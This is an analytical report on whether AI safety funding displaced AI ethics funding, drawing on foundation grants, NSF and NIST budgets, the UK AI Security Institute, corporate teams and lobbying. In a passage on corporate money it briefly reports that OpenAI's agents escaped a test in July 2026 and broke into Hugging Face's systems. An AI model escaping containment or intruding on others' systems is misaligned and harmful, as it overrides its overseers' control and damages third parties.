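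Grants also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The Ford Foundation gave the league a one-year grant of $212,000 in 2019 and $121,330 the next year, a fall of more than 40% three years before the extinction statement. Small grants can also have very specific purposes. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs*, the foundation's $25,000 grant to the league in 2020 paid for the team to attend the Sundance premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about their work.

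The 2025 grants are more useful, since donors had two years to change their minds by then. Ford Foundation's *General Support* raised Ford's payments to DAIR to $714,000 a year. The league's new Ford grant is worth $355,000 a year, less than the 2023 grant but more than three times the 2021 one. MacArthur's support for DAIR fell slightly, from $500,000 a year in 2021 to about $436,000 a year in MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*.

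Because these grants overlap, yearly support is clearer when each grant is spread over its term. Calculated this way, Ford's combined support for the league and DAIR was about $0.5 million in 2022, $0.9 million in 2023, $1.2 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. The grants in the table provide $1.1 million for 2026, excluding any money from Humanity AI's pool. The fall in 2026 partly reflects timing, since some grants end during the year and Ford may replace them. But if Ford gives the league no further money, the league's income from Ford after June 2026 will be 36% below its 2024 level.

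This series is easy to get wrong because small organisations often receive money through a larger charity that handles their accounts. The league has used at least four: YarnLabs, New Venture Fund, Code for Science and Society, and Allied Media Projects. Someone who searched Ford's records for only one of these names would miss grants made through the others, and the league's funding would seem to start and stop. Code for Science and Society also received grants for DAIR and, from the MacArthur Foundation, for a network of researchers on algorithmic accountability. Counting everything the charity received as the income of any one of these projects would therefore overstate it.

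### Democracy, justice and the arts

The best account of how these donors make funding decisions is *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), published by the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 14 foundations and supported 30 organisations in 2023. The report combines a survey of those organisations with interviews at 11 foundations that had not yet joined the fund and research on 32 others.

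The organisations named 41 philanthropic funders but depended on far fewer. Two-thirds received money from at least one of the Fund's member foundations. For core funding, which pays for salaries and rent rather than a particular project, they relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate. Some of those foundations were reconsidering their priorities, and several grantees were worried. Many organisations said they would have to cut their AI work sharply, or stop it, if nobody replaced the Fund's grants when they ended. AI ethics in Europe was thus vulnerable in a similar way to AI safety, which gets most of its money from one couple.

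The survey can't fill the gap in the European series, because it has no total in euros. Replies were voluntary and followed no common format, and grantees feared that discussing their finances openly would hurt their chances of getting grants.

Few of the 41 funders had a programme on AI. Most gave under headings such as democracy, human rights or social justice, and a foundation usually took up AI because one person on its staff pushed for it. At one foundation, a programme manager with a background in computer science persuaded colleagues to consider how technology affected their existing work. At another, a manager working on extremism among young immigrants wanted to include disinformation spread by AI, but expected the foundation's leaders to refuse because they did not want to "dilute" its work. The Fund concluded that it had to overcome a belief among foundations that AI was a "zero-sum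 game" which took money from their existing priorities.

So there is something like a fixed pool here, but AI ethics competes for it with other causes that the same foundation supports. Once the board has set next year's budget for democracy, an extra grant for work on algorithms may leave too little to renew a press-freedom group's grant. The Fund also blamed the shortage of money on the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation, but not on AI safety.

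American donors work similarly. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* presents its AI grants as support for democratic oversight, and Ford lists four of the eight grants to the league and DAIR described above under civil and human rights as well as technology. The Rockefeller Foundation funded DAIR alongside Black in AI, a group that helps Black researchers enter the field, and its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* presents both grants as a way to build equity into AI. If Ford had turned the league down, the money would more likely have gone to another civil-rights group than to a laboratory studying alignment.

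Mozilla has tried to persuade other foundations that they need not choose between AI and the causes they support. Alotta and colleagues advise them to assume that AI already affects those causes, from housing to climate justice. A grant to study tenant screening then serves both housing and AI ethics. But if a foundation only relabels part of its housing budget as AI work, funding for AI ethics will appear to grow even though the foundation is spending no more than before.

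The timing of American grants also suggests that AI safety was not the main cause of any shortage. A programme manager at MacArthur told the European Fund that American foundations had greatly increased their support around 2017, and again in 2020, when police killings of African Americans led donors to pay more attention to bias in AI. Hardly any new funders had appeared since. Interest in funding work on bias was already declining by the time of the interview, which took place no later than June 2023. Foundations move slowly, so the decline had probably begun before anyone signed the extinction statement. Someone comparing funding from 2020 to 2024 could easily misattribute the decline to AI safety.

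Meanwhile, excitement about ChatGPT was helping European groups make their case. Fondation de France, which brings together more than 900 foundations, planned to make digital technology one of three main subjects in its five-year strategy, and its representative said the publicity made members much easier to convince. This is some evidence that the pool can expand, although the help came from general interest in AI. The European AI & Society Fund also warned that this interest was turning into grants too slowly.

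The two fields can still compete directly when one foundation funds both. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings of scientists about AI safety, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. It took the 2026 part from its budget for democracy and rights.

A larger loss could come from donors who never gave to AI ethics. The European AI & Society Fund complained of a "flood of Silicon Valley money" into effective altruism. Omidyar and Hoffman used technology fortunes to support work on fairness, and if warnings of extinction drew similar people to AI safety first, the loss would not appear in Ford's or MacArthur's records. It is hard to say how many such donors there were. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2023 that technology billionaires mostly preferred to fund AI's benefits. The European Fund found that, with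 a few exceptions, their new foundations had little contact with established ones and gave their founders more control. Many of these billionaires would probably not have funded groups like DAIR, which Gebru founded to do research free of the technology industry's influence.

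## Government money

Governments, unlike most foundations, often pay for both AI safety and AI ethics. Their money reaches the two fields through research councils, which give grants to universities, through institutes that test AI systems, and through regulators, which enforce laws that cover AI and much else. One field can take money from the other only where the same people decide on funding for both, and whether they do varies among councils, institutes and regulators.

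At a research council, officials choose the subject of each call for proposals, and scientists rank the applications. A study of biased hiring software and a study of self-driving cars would usually go to separate calls, so the two fields compete mainly when officials decide which calls to open. At an institute, ministers or legislators set the budget and staff do most of the work, so there are few grants for outside ethics groups to compete for. Regulators' spending is the hardest to count. A privacy regulator that investigates a welfare algorithm pays its lawyers out of its general budget, and nobody records the cost as money for AI ethics. Government figures therefore probably understate spending on ethics by more than spending on safety, which has institutes with their own budgets.

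The sums below are for the United States and Britain. They leave out the EU and Canada, where the balance may be different.

### Two programmes at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides 87% of the US government's money for basic research in computer science, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. The NSF has run one programme close to AI ethics (Fairness in AI, from 2019) and one close to AI safety (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from 2023). Each had a private partner and planned total funding of $20 million.

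Amazon partnered with NSF on fairness, and each agreed to commit up to $10 million over three years. In the first call, NSF expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects about subjects such as accountability and bias in data, and it gave Amazon no part in choosing the winners. Brookings, which receives donations from both NSF and Amazon, contacted some of the grantees and found none with concerns about the selection. Its essay also pointed out that the programme sought AI systems that people would readily accept, and that large technology companies such as Amazon would benefit enormously from more public trust in AI.

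The projects were plainly about AI ethics. One team asked people what kind of fairness they wanted from an algorithm that helps judges decide on bail. Respondents slightly preferred that it wrongly keep people in jail at the same rate in two racial groups, rather than be equally accurate overall for both. Another team tested whether users of an online system could pool data on how it treated them and detect discrimination that no single user could see. The last round, in 2022, included work on risk scores in juvenile justice and on AI-assisted graduate admissions.

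NSF's fairness programme with Amazon funded 21 projects in its first two years, 11 of them in the 2021 round. In 2022 it added 13 more, worth up to $9.5 million, or about $730,000 each. At that average, all 34 projects would have cost about $25 million, so the programme may have exceeded its planned $20 million. The awards on NSF's own list add up to much less because the list leaves out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains.

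NSF's partners for the second programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine-learning parts, such as a delivery robot or a program that recommends medical treatment. NSF asked for systems with strong guarantees of safety, backed by mathematics or tests, even in conditions their designers had not foreseen. It planned to spend $10 million a year for two years, on about nine projects a year. Employees of the two partners could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid.

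| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals due | 2019 to August 2021 | May 2023 and January 2024 |
| Partner | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Planned total | $20 million | $20 million |
| Partner's part | About $10 million | $5 million |
| NSF's part | About $10 million | About $15 million |
| NSF's part per year | $3.3 million | $7.5 million |
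| Awards | 34 | 11 in the first round |

The split in the last column assumes that the $20 million includes the $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave NSF to regrant. If so, NSF put more of its own money into safety than into fairness, and more than twice as much per year. The only firm figure for the safety programme is the $10.9 million that NSF awarded to 11 projects in the first round. The rest of the $20 million is best treated as planned spending.

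But much of this "safety" differs from AI safety as this report uses the term. Most of the 11 projects are about robots, vehicles, power grids and other machines that must not fail when something unusual happens. A Harvard project on generative AI covers both near-term and long-term safety, which comes closer to the concerns of people who fear a catastrophe. A project at UCLA and the University of Illinois aims to keep AI programs in line with human values and also to prevent discrimination, so it could count as ethics. The call lists criminal justice and finance systems, but it also names systems that competently achieve "unintended objectives", which is the alignment problem.

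Open Philanthropy listed its $5 million under potential risks from advanced AI, so that part counts as AI safety by the funder's stated purpose. It is philanthropic money, although researchers received it from a government agency. NSF's $15 million is harder to classify. A strict count would include the Harvard project and perhaps one or two others, and leave the rest out of both fields.

### Whether safety replaced fairness

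The dates suggest that NSF's safety programme did not replace its fairness programme. Amazon and NSF agreed in 2019 to fund the fairness programme for three years, and it ended as planned, before ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction. Its last call closed on 3 August 2021, nearly 19 months before the first safety call came out. NSF also could not simply have moved the money to safety, because half of it was Amazon's and Amazon had offered it for work on fairness.

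NSF could have used its own half of the money to renew the fairness programme instead of starting the safety one, because the same division, Information and Intelligent Systems, helped to run both. Todd Leen, who helped direct the fairness programme, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away from these important research issues" and that its general computer science directorate would take them on. The essay warned that fairness would then lose its separate budget line and that NSF would no longer report on the projects together. It asked for $5 million to $10 million a year set aside for fairness.

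It is very hard to tell whether NSF spent less on fairness after 2022. The dedicated money disappeared, but researchers could still apply for general grants, where fairness has no separate budget line. NSF and its partners also announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes whose work includes ethical and trustworthy AI, which is seven times the planned budget of the fairness programme. But the institutes also do basic AI research, so it would be unfair to count all of the money as ethics funding.

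Both programmes were tiny compared with NSF's other spending on AI. NSF asked Congress for $868 million for AI, broadly defined, in 2021 and got all of it. Running the two programmes side by side would have cost NSF about $11 million a year, or 1.2% of that sum. A shortage of money can't have forced NSF to choose between them, although limits on officials' time or their sense of what was urgent might have.

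Research on the ethics of a technology has also tended to grow with spending on the technology. Brookings cites the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 alongside a long line of research on the ethical, legal and social side of genetics. Similarly, NSF began to fund 21 exploratory grants on AI and society in 2018, before the fairness programme began. If ethics funding depends on the size of the AI budget in this way, it competes mainly with the rest of AI research, of which AI safety is only a small part.

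NSF has archived the safety programme, whose final deadline was in January 2024. By the start of 2025, neither programme was taking applications.

### Cuts and new names in 2025

Britain renamed its institute first, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), published by ADS, a trade body for defence and security companies, reported that the new name reflected a focus on serious security risks and crime. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023.

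Renaming an organization doesn't in itself change its budget. But if staff stopped some work on bias at the same time, money could have moved from ethics to safety without changing the total, and the published figures would not show it.

The following month the institute opened a Challenge Fund for researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world. DSIT, the British technology department, said the institute would give priority to work that could not go ahead without its support. This rule is sensible for a public funder in a field where philanthropy is growing fast because, if staff applied it well, the fund paid for extra research instead of projects that a foundation would have supported.

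In the United States, NSF terminated grants in 2025 that it linked to diversity or misinformation. The award totals above predate those terminations. This report has no count of how many of the terminated grants were about AI, so it gives no figure for the loss to AI ethics. Fairness research was probably more exposed than safety research. The first fairness call asked for AI that people would accept whatever their gender, age or income, and encouraged applicants to plan for wider participation in computing. A search for grants connected with diversity would be much more likely to pick out that sort of project than one on power grids.

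However, the fairness programme itself had little funding left to cut by then. Its first awards could run for up to three years. If NSF kept that limit, even the 2022 projects would have been close to finishing, while the first round of safety awards could have had a year or more left. Any large loss to fairness research must have been among NSF's general grants, where it is hard to identify because fairness no longer has its own budget line.

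The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in the year. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The administration also proposed deep cuts to NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. It asked for $831.9 million for all of NIST (NIST, 2025) and $3.9 billion for NSF, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

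Congress rejected the administration's request and gave NSF $8.75 billion and NIST $1.85 billion, more than twice what the administration wanted in each case. NIST's total rose from $1.16 billion the year before, but Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, show that $663 million of the new total was for projects picked by members of Congress, including $258 million for outside construction. Money for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

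Congress also told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, the former safety institute. Federal Budget IQ, which follows US government spending, quotes these instructions from the statement that accompanied the law. In April 2026, members of the House repeated the sums in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) and asked for full funding of NIST's work on testing, security and interpretability.

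The remaining $45 million or more funds general measurement research rather than AI ethics, though some of that research may be useful to people who audit systems for bias. Determining how the renaming affected CAISI's budget would require comparing its $10 million with what the institute spent in 2024 under its old name.

### The institutes' budgets in 2026

| Institute | Period | Amount | Status |
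|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned budget |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned budget |
| AISI | Not stated | £120 million extra | Announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI | Fiscal year 2026 | $10 million to $11 million | Law and agency figure |
| CAISI | Fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | Request |

The British institute's £66 million is roughly $86 million at about $1.30 to the pound, nearly eight times CAISI's budget. Together, the two government institutes had less than a third of the $351 million that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, committed to AI safety in 2025.

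The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget by $17 million for 2027. Gates and Szakal give the current budget as $11.0 million. Part of the increase would fund AI safety work, in which CAISI would test commercial AI systems for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The rest would fund studying Chinese models and helping American companies sell AI abroad, which aren't safety work. NIST's budget office doesn't say how CAISI would divide the money.

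This money would also be reallocated. The same request cuts NIST's laboratory programmes by $115 million, so if CAISI got its $17 million, the other programmes would lose about $132 million. NIST plans to protect its spending on AI as a whole, along with quantum research, cybersecurity and a few other subjects. The cuts would more likely fall on laboratories that have nothing to do with AI than on any group studying fairness.

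None of this was law by mid-November. The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026), reported in late September that Senate negotiators still had not agreed on overall spending and that most of the work would wait until after the November elections. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) version of the bill, dated 12 November, was still a draft. A separate bill to make CAISI permanent passed the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but such a law only authorises spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

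The US government probably didn't cut ethics research to pay for safety. NSF and NIST get their budgets from the same spending bill, so Congress could in principle pay for CAISI by cutting grants for fairness research. But for 2027 the administration again wants to cut NSF's budget to about $4 billion, and the cut of $4.75 billion is about 280 times the increase it wants for CAISI. If Congress agreed, university researchers in both fields would lose money, and CAISI would replace very little of it even for safety researchers, because it mostly does its own testing. The 2025 terminations probably did fall more heavily on ethics, but they targeted research on diversity and misinformation in every subject NSF funds, and the money wasn't needed for AI safety.

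Before the British institute's budget grew, DSIT (2025) planned to cut it by 9% in 2026/27, to £60 million, and then hold it there for three more years "to maintain current operations". A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, and testing larger AI models takes more computing power. The four-year total of £240 million was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so adding the two figures would count the institute's money twice.

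The government changed course in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, a 50% increase on its four-year plan. The Treasury didn't say what period the money would cover. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology industry's trade body techUK, describes the Budget's money for AI security as new but the quantum funding as existing money repackaged. techUK had lobbied for more money for the institute and welcomed the increase, but it had no obvious reason to pass off old money as new for AI security and not for quantum.

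The institute's £120 million was part of more than £415 million that techUK counts as AI security funding. Most of the rest is for using AI against other dangers. The largest item, £165 million for biosecurity, includes money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and for medical countermeasures. Another £130 million is for cyber defence. These projects might limit the damage if someone used AI to make a pathogen or attack a power station, but they would be worth having even without that risk. Counting the whole £415 million as AI safety funding would greatly overstate the increase.

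The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, go out of control. Together with the institute's money, this brings the total for AI safety to £160 million.

British ethics research depends mainly on UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the country's research councils. UKRI funded responsible-AI programmes while the Taskforce and the institute were growing. This report has no total for those programmes to compare with the institute's budget. UKRI's general AI funding can't be used instead, because it also covers work such as a system that finds faults on railways and a brain atlas used in trials for diseases such as Alzheimer's. The UK government says UKRI has committed a record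 £1.6 billion over four years directly to the AI sector and spends more on AI through its other budgets. Research on fairness and accountability would have to receive the equivalent of 15% of the £1.6 billion to match the institute's original £240 million, and more than a fifth to match £360 million.

The Budget's nearest equivalent for ethics was money to study AI's effect on jobs. The Treasury announced £10 million a year for this, and techUK lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, which may be the same money. If research on jobs counts as ethics, both fields gained from the Budget, though safety gained about seven times as much.

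## Corporate money

Companies that develop AI spend money on issues related to its harms in four ways. They employ their own researchers, give grants to outsiders, sponsor academic conferences, and pay for lobbying and elections. Political spending is the easiest to measure, because American law makes companies report much of it. Spending on staff is the hardest to measure, although it may be the largest.

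| Channel | What is public | What has to be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Team launches and closures, and a few headcounts | Salaries, computing power, and how much of each job is about harm |
| Grants | Announcements, and tax filings by company foundations | Most payments by the companies themselves, and the value of free software |
| Conferences | Sponsors' names and sponsorship tiers | Many of the amounts |
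| Politics | Lobbying totals and topics, and gifts to election committees | The side a company took in meetings, and donors to political nonprofits |

### Ethics teams and safety teams

Outsiders usually estimate a team's cost by multiplying its headcount by a guessed cost per person. AI Impacts used $300,000 per person per year for the 2010s. Google said in 2021 that it planned to employ 200 ethics researchers, who would have cost $60 million a year at that rate. Microsoft said in 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. At the same rate, the full-time staff alone would have cost about $36 million a year. McAleese estimated that the safety teams of all AI companies cost $32 million in 2023.

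So companies may once have spent more on ethics staff than on safety staff, the opposite of the pattern in philanthropy. But Google's 200 was a target, and much of what Microsoft calls responsible AI consists of checking products before release. The method also leaves out computing power, which safety researchers who experiment on big models need in large amounts.

Both kinds of team have had a hard time since 2020.

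| Team | What happened | Conditions at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Lost both its leaders between December 2020 and February 2021 | Growing, with plans to double its ethics research staff |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Laid off all but one member in November 2022 | Elon Musk had just bought the company and cut about half its staff |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven in late 2022, and closed in March 2023 | 10,000 layoffs, and a rush to put OpenAI's models into products |
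| Meta, Responsible AI | Broke up in November 2023, when most members moved to generative AI | About 21,000 job cuts since late 2022, and a push into new AI products |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders resigned | Growing very fast, with heavy demand for computing power |

If safety teams had displaced ethics teams, ethics teams should have shrunk at companies where safety teams were growing. Twitter had no team working on catastrophic risk. Meta's leaders were openly sceptical of catastrophic risk, and Nick Clegg complained about futuristic predictions the same month the company broke up its Responsible AI team. At Microsoft, an executive told the ethics team in 2022 that top managers wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, so it didn't abandon the work altogether.

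Google is a better test because it had both kinds of team. In early 2024 it broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new products for ethical problems. Within weeks Google DeepMind announced a new organisation for AI safety and alignment. The timing is consistent with safety work displacing ethics work. But Google moved many of the reviewers to its trust and safety staff, and the DeepMind organisation also worked on present harms such as bad medical advice, so the changes may have been mostly a reorganisation.

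OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it became a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity with every new data centre. But Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that safety had taken second place to products.

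Layoffs explain the losses at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta fairly well. They can't explain the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because the company was hiring and its revenue was rising. Computing power was scarce there, and the team competed for it with the people training and running OpenAI's products. Ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta also lost out to products. There is no good evidence in any of the five cases that a company cut one kind of team to pay for the other. Counting closed teams also overstates the loss of staff, since Meta and OpenAI both moved members elsewhere in the company.

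An accident can push spending the other way. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The money is meant to provide operators of essential services with AI tools, training and technical aid, starting in the United States. Part of it will be OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company depends on how it prices them. Because the money goes to outsiders, the commitment doesn't show how many of OpenAI's own staff moved to safety or security after the break-in. It is better left out of the total for AI safety, like the cyberdefence money in the British Budget.

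### Company grants and the OpenAI Foundation

Grants from AI companies were small until recently. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI ran two grant rounds that year. One offered $10 million for research on superalignment, with support from the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The other offered $1 million for ten experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. If the smaller round counts as ethics, OpenAI offered about ten times as much for safety.

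Tax filings give a fuller record of the OpenAI Foundation's giving, which totaled $7.6 million in 2024. About a quarter of that went to two grants reported in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026): $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, and $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley. Earlier filings are a poor measure of giving because the nonprofit ran a laboratory until 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit business. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

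The foundation became very rich when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It gave about $41 million that year, nearly all of it in the community grants described earlier.

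In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year for all its causes, including medical research, jobs and children's mental health. By early December it had approved commitments of $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is about 24 times the earlier $41 million but only 0.6% of the foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion, but it isn't legally a private foundation. To give at that rate it would probably have to sell a lot of OpenAI shares.

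AI safety's share of the $1 billion is unclear. The AI resilience grants, at more than $130 million, would be about 13%, but not all of them are for AI safety. Manifund's forecast of $250 million for AI safety would be 25%. The foundation's biggest published round in the autumn went to neither field. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts or journalism. The nonprofits can spend the money as they like and use any company's AI tools, or none.

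The OpenAI Foundation's other website news in September was about voice technology, public health data and forecasts for small farmers. That month the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board, and he may push it towards safety. But Jacob Trefethen, whom it hired from Coefficient Giving, runs its work on diseases.

The foundation's grants are some evidence that the pool is expanding. It gave so little before 2025 that its safety grants can hardly have replaced earlier grants to ethics groups. However, those groups have gained little from it so far, and its chair, Bret Taylor, described AI resilience as a core focus for 2026. The money also depends on OpenAI's value, so a grantee that studied the harms of OpenAI's products would be relying on their commercial success to pay its staff.

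### Universities and conferences

That conflict of interest predates the foundation. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for evidence of money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted 49 professors as working on AI ethics because each had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

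| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, of everyone | Any financial tie, where known | Any financial tie, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| 135 working on AI | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| 49 with an ethics paper | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure represents 32 of the 33 professors whose records were complete enough to classify. A single fellowship on a CV was enough to establish a tie, but ruling out ties required a full record, so professors without ties were more likely to end up among the 16 unknowns. With those 16 included, the share with ties would be between 65%, if none of them had one, and 98%, if all of them did. A tie could also be an internship or a doctoral fellowship from many years earlier.

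Professors who had written about ethics received direct funding at the same rate as AI professors in general, so companies may just have been paying for AI research, some of which happened to be about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any intention to influence academics. They argue that researchers who need grants will drift towards questions a company likes, such as how to define fairness mathematically, and away from whether anyone should build the product.

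Large technology companies also sponsored the AI ethics conference FAccT in each of its first three years. Google sponsored it all three times, and Microsoft and Facebook twice each. By then, at least two such companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with current or recent ties to one of the companies. The exception, a workshop on AI in finance, had four heads of AI at big banks among its organisers. But in 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship after the company forced out the leaders of its Ethical AI team.

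*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) covers AI research as a whole. It found that universities still produced the vast majority of papers, but that papers with a company author received more citations and much more attention online. It also describes a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, in which company and university papers used words about social impact at similar rates. Companies were therefore not avoiding the subject, though word counts can't distinguish criticism of a product from praise.

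These studies show that AI ethics had plenty of corporate money before the quarrel of 2023, but they can't show which field depended more on companies because they don't count AI safety researchers separately. Some critics' view of AI safety as the industry's field and AI ethics as the independent one fits groups such as DAIR better than it fits university departments.

### Lobbying and elections

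Many critics suspect that companies use talk of extinction to distract legislators. If they are right, the biggest spenders against regulation would ignore or even support laws on catastrophic risk, and spend their money fighting laws on discrimination or privacy instead. Political spending in 2025 and 2026 provides a rough test.

Lobbying reports are the weaker evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia all reported record lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog group POGO, puts their combined spending at $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the three companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which would make the companies hard to compare with one another but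 shouldn't change the sum of their filings.

Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in that quarter, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The companies best known for warning about advanced AI are still fairly small lobbyists. In the first half of the year, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

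The lobbying topics include both kinds of harm. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* lists children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres among Anthropic's topics, and copyright, cybersecurity tests and oversight of AI safety among OpenAI's. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a topic in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular rule. Companies on opposite sides of a children's safety bill could file the same report.

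Election spending is more informative because the groups chose candidates. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. One, Leading the Future, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm together gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The other, Public First, wants stricter rules, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave it $1 million.

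NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their combined spending exceeds what Humanity AI's ten foundations have pledged to spend in a year. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but these also shrank when the Brockmans backed out of a second $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in late 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million. The network's nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors.

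The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to plan for catastrophic harm and report serious incidents, so it is an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for both sides, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent in all primaries. The industry's main opponents of regulation spent heavily to defeat a politician known for a law on catastrophic risk, which would be strange if they wanted such laws as a distraction.

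Of these two networks, the one that wanted regulation spent more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong for the two networks but closer to the truth for technology donors as a whole. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

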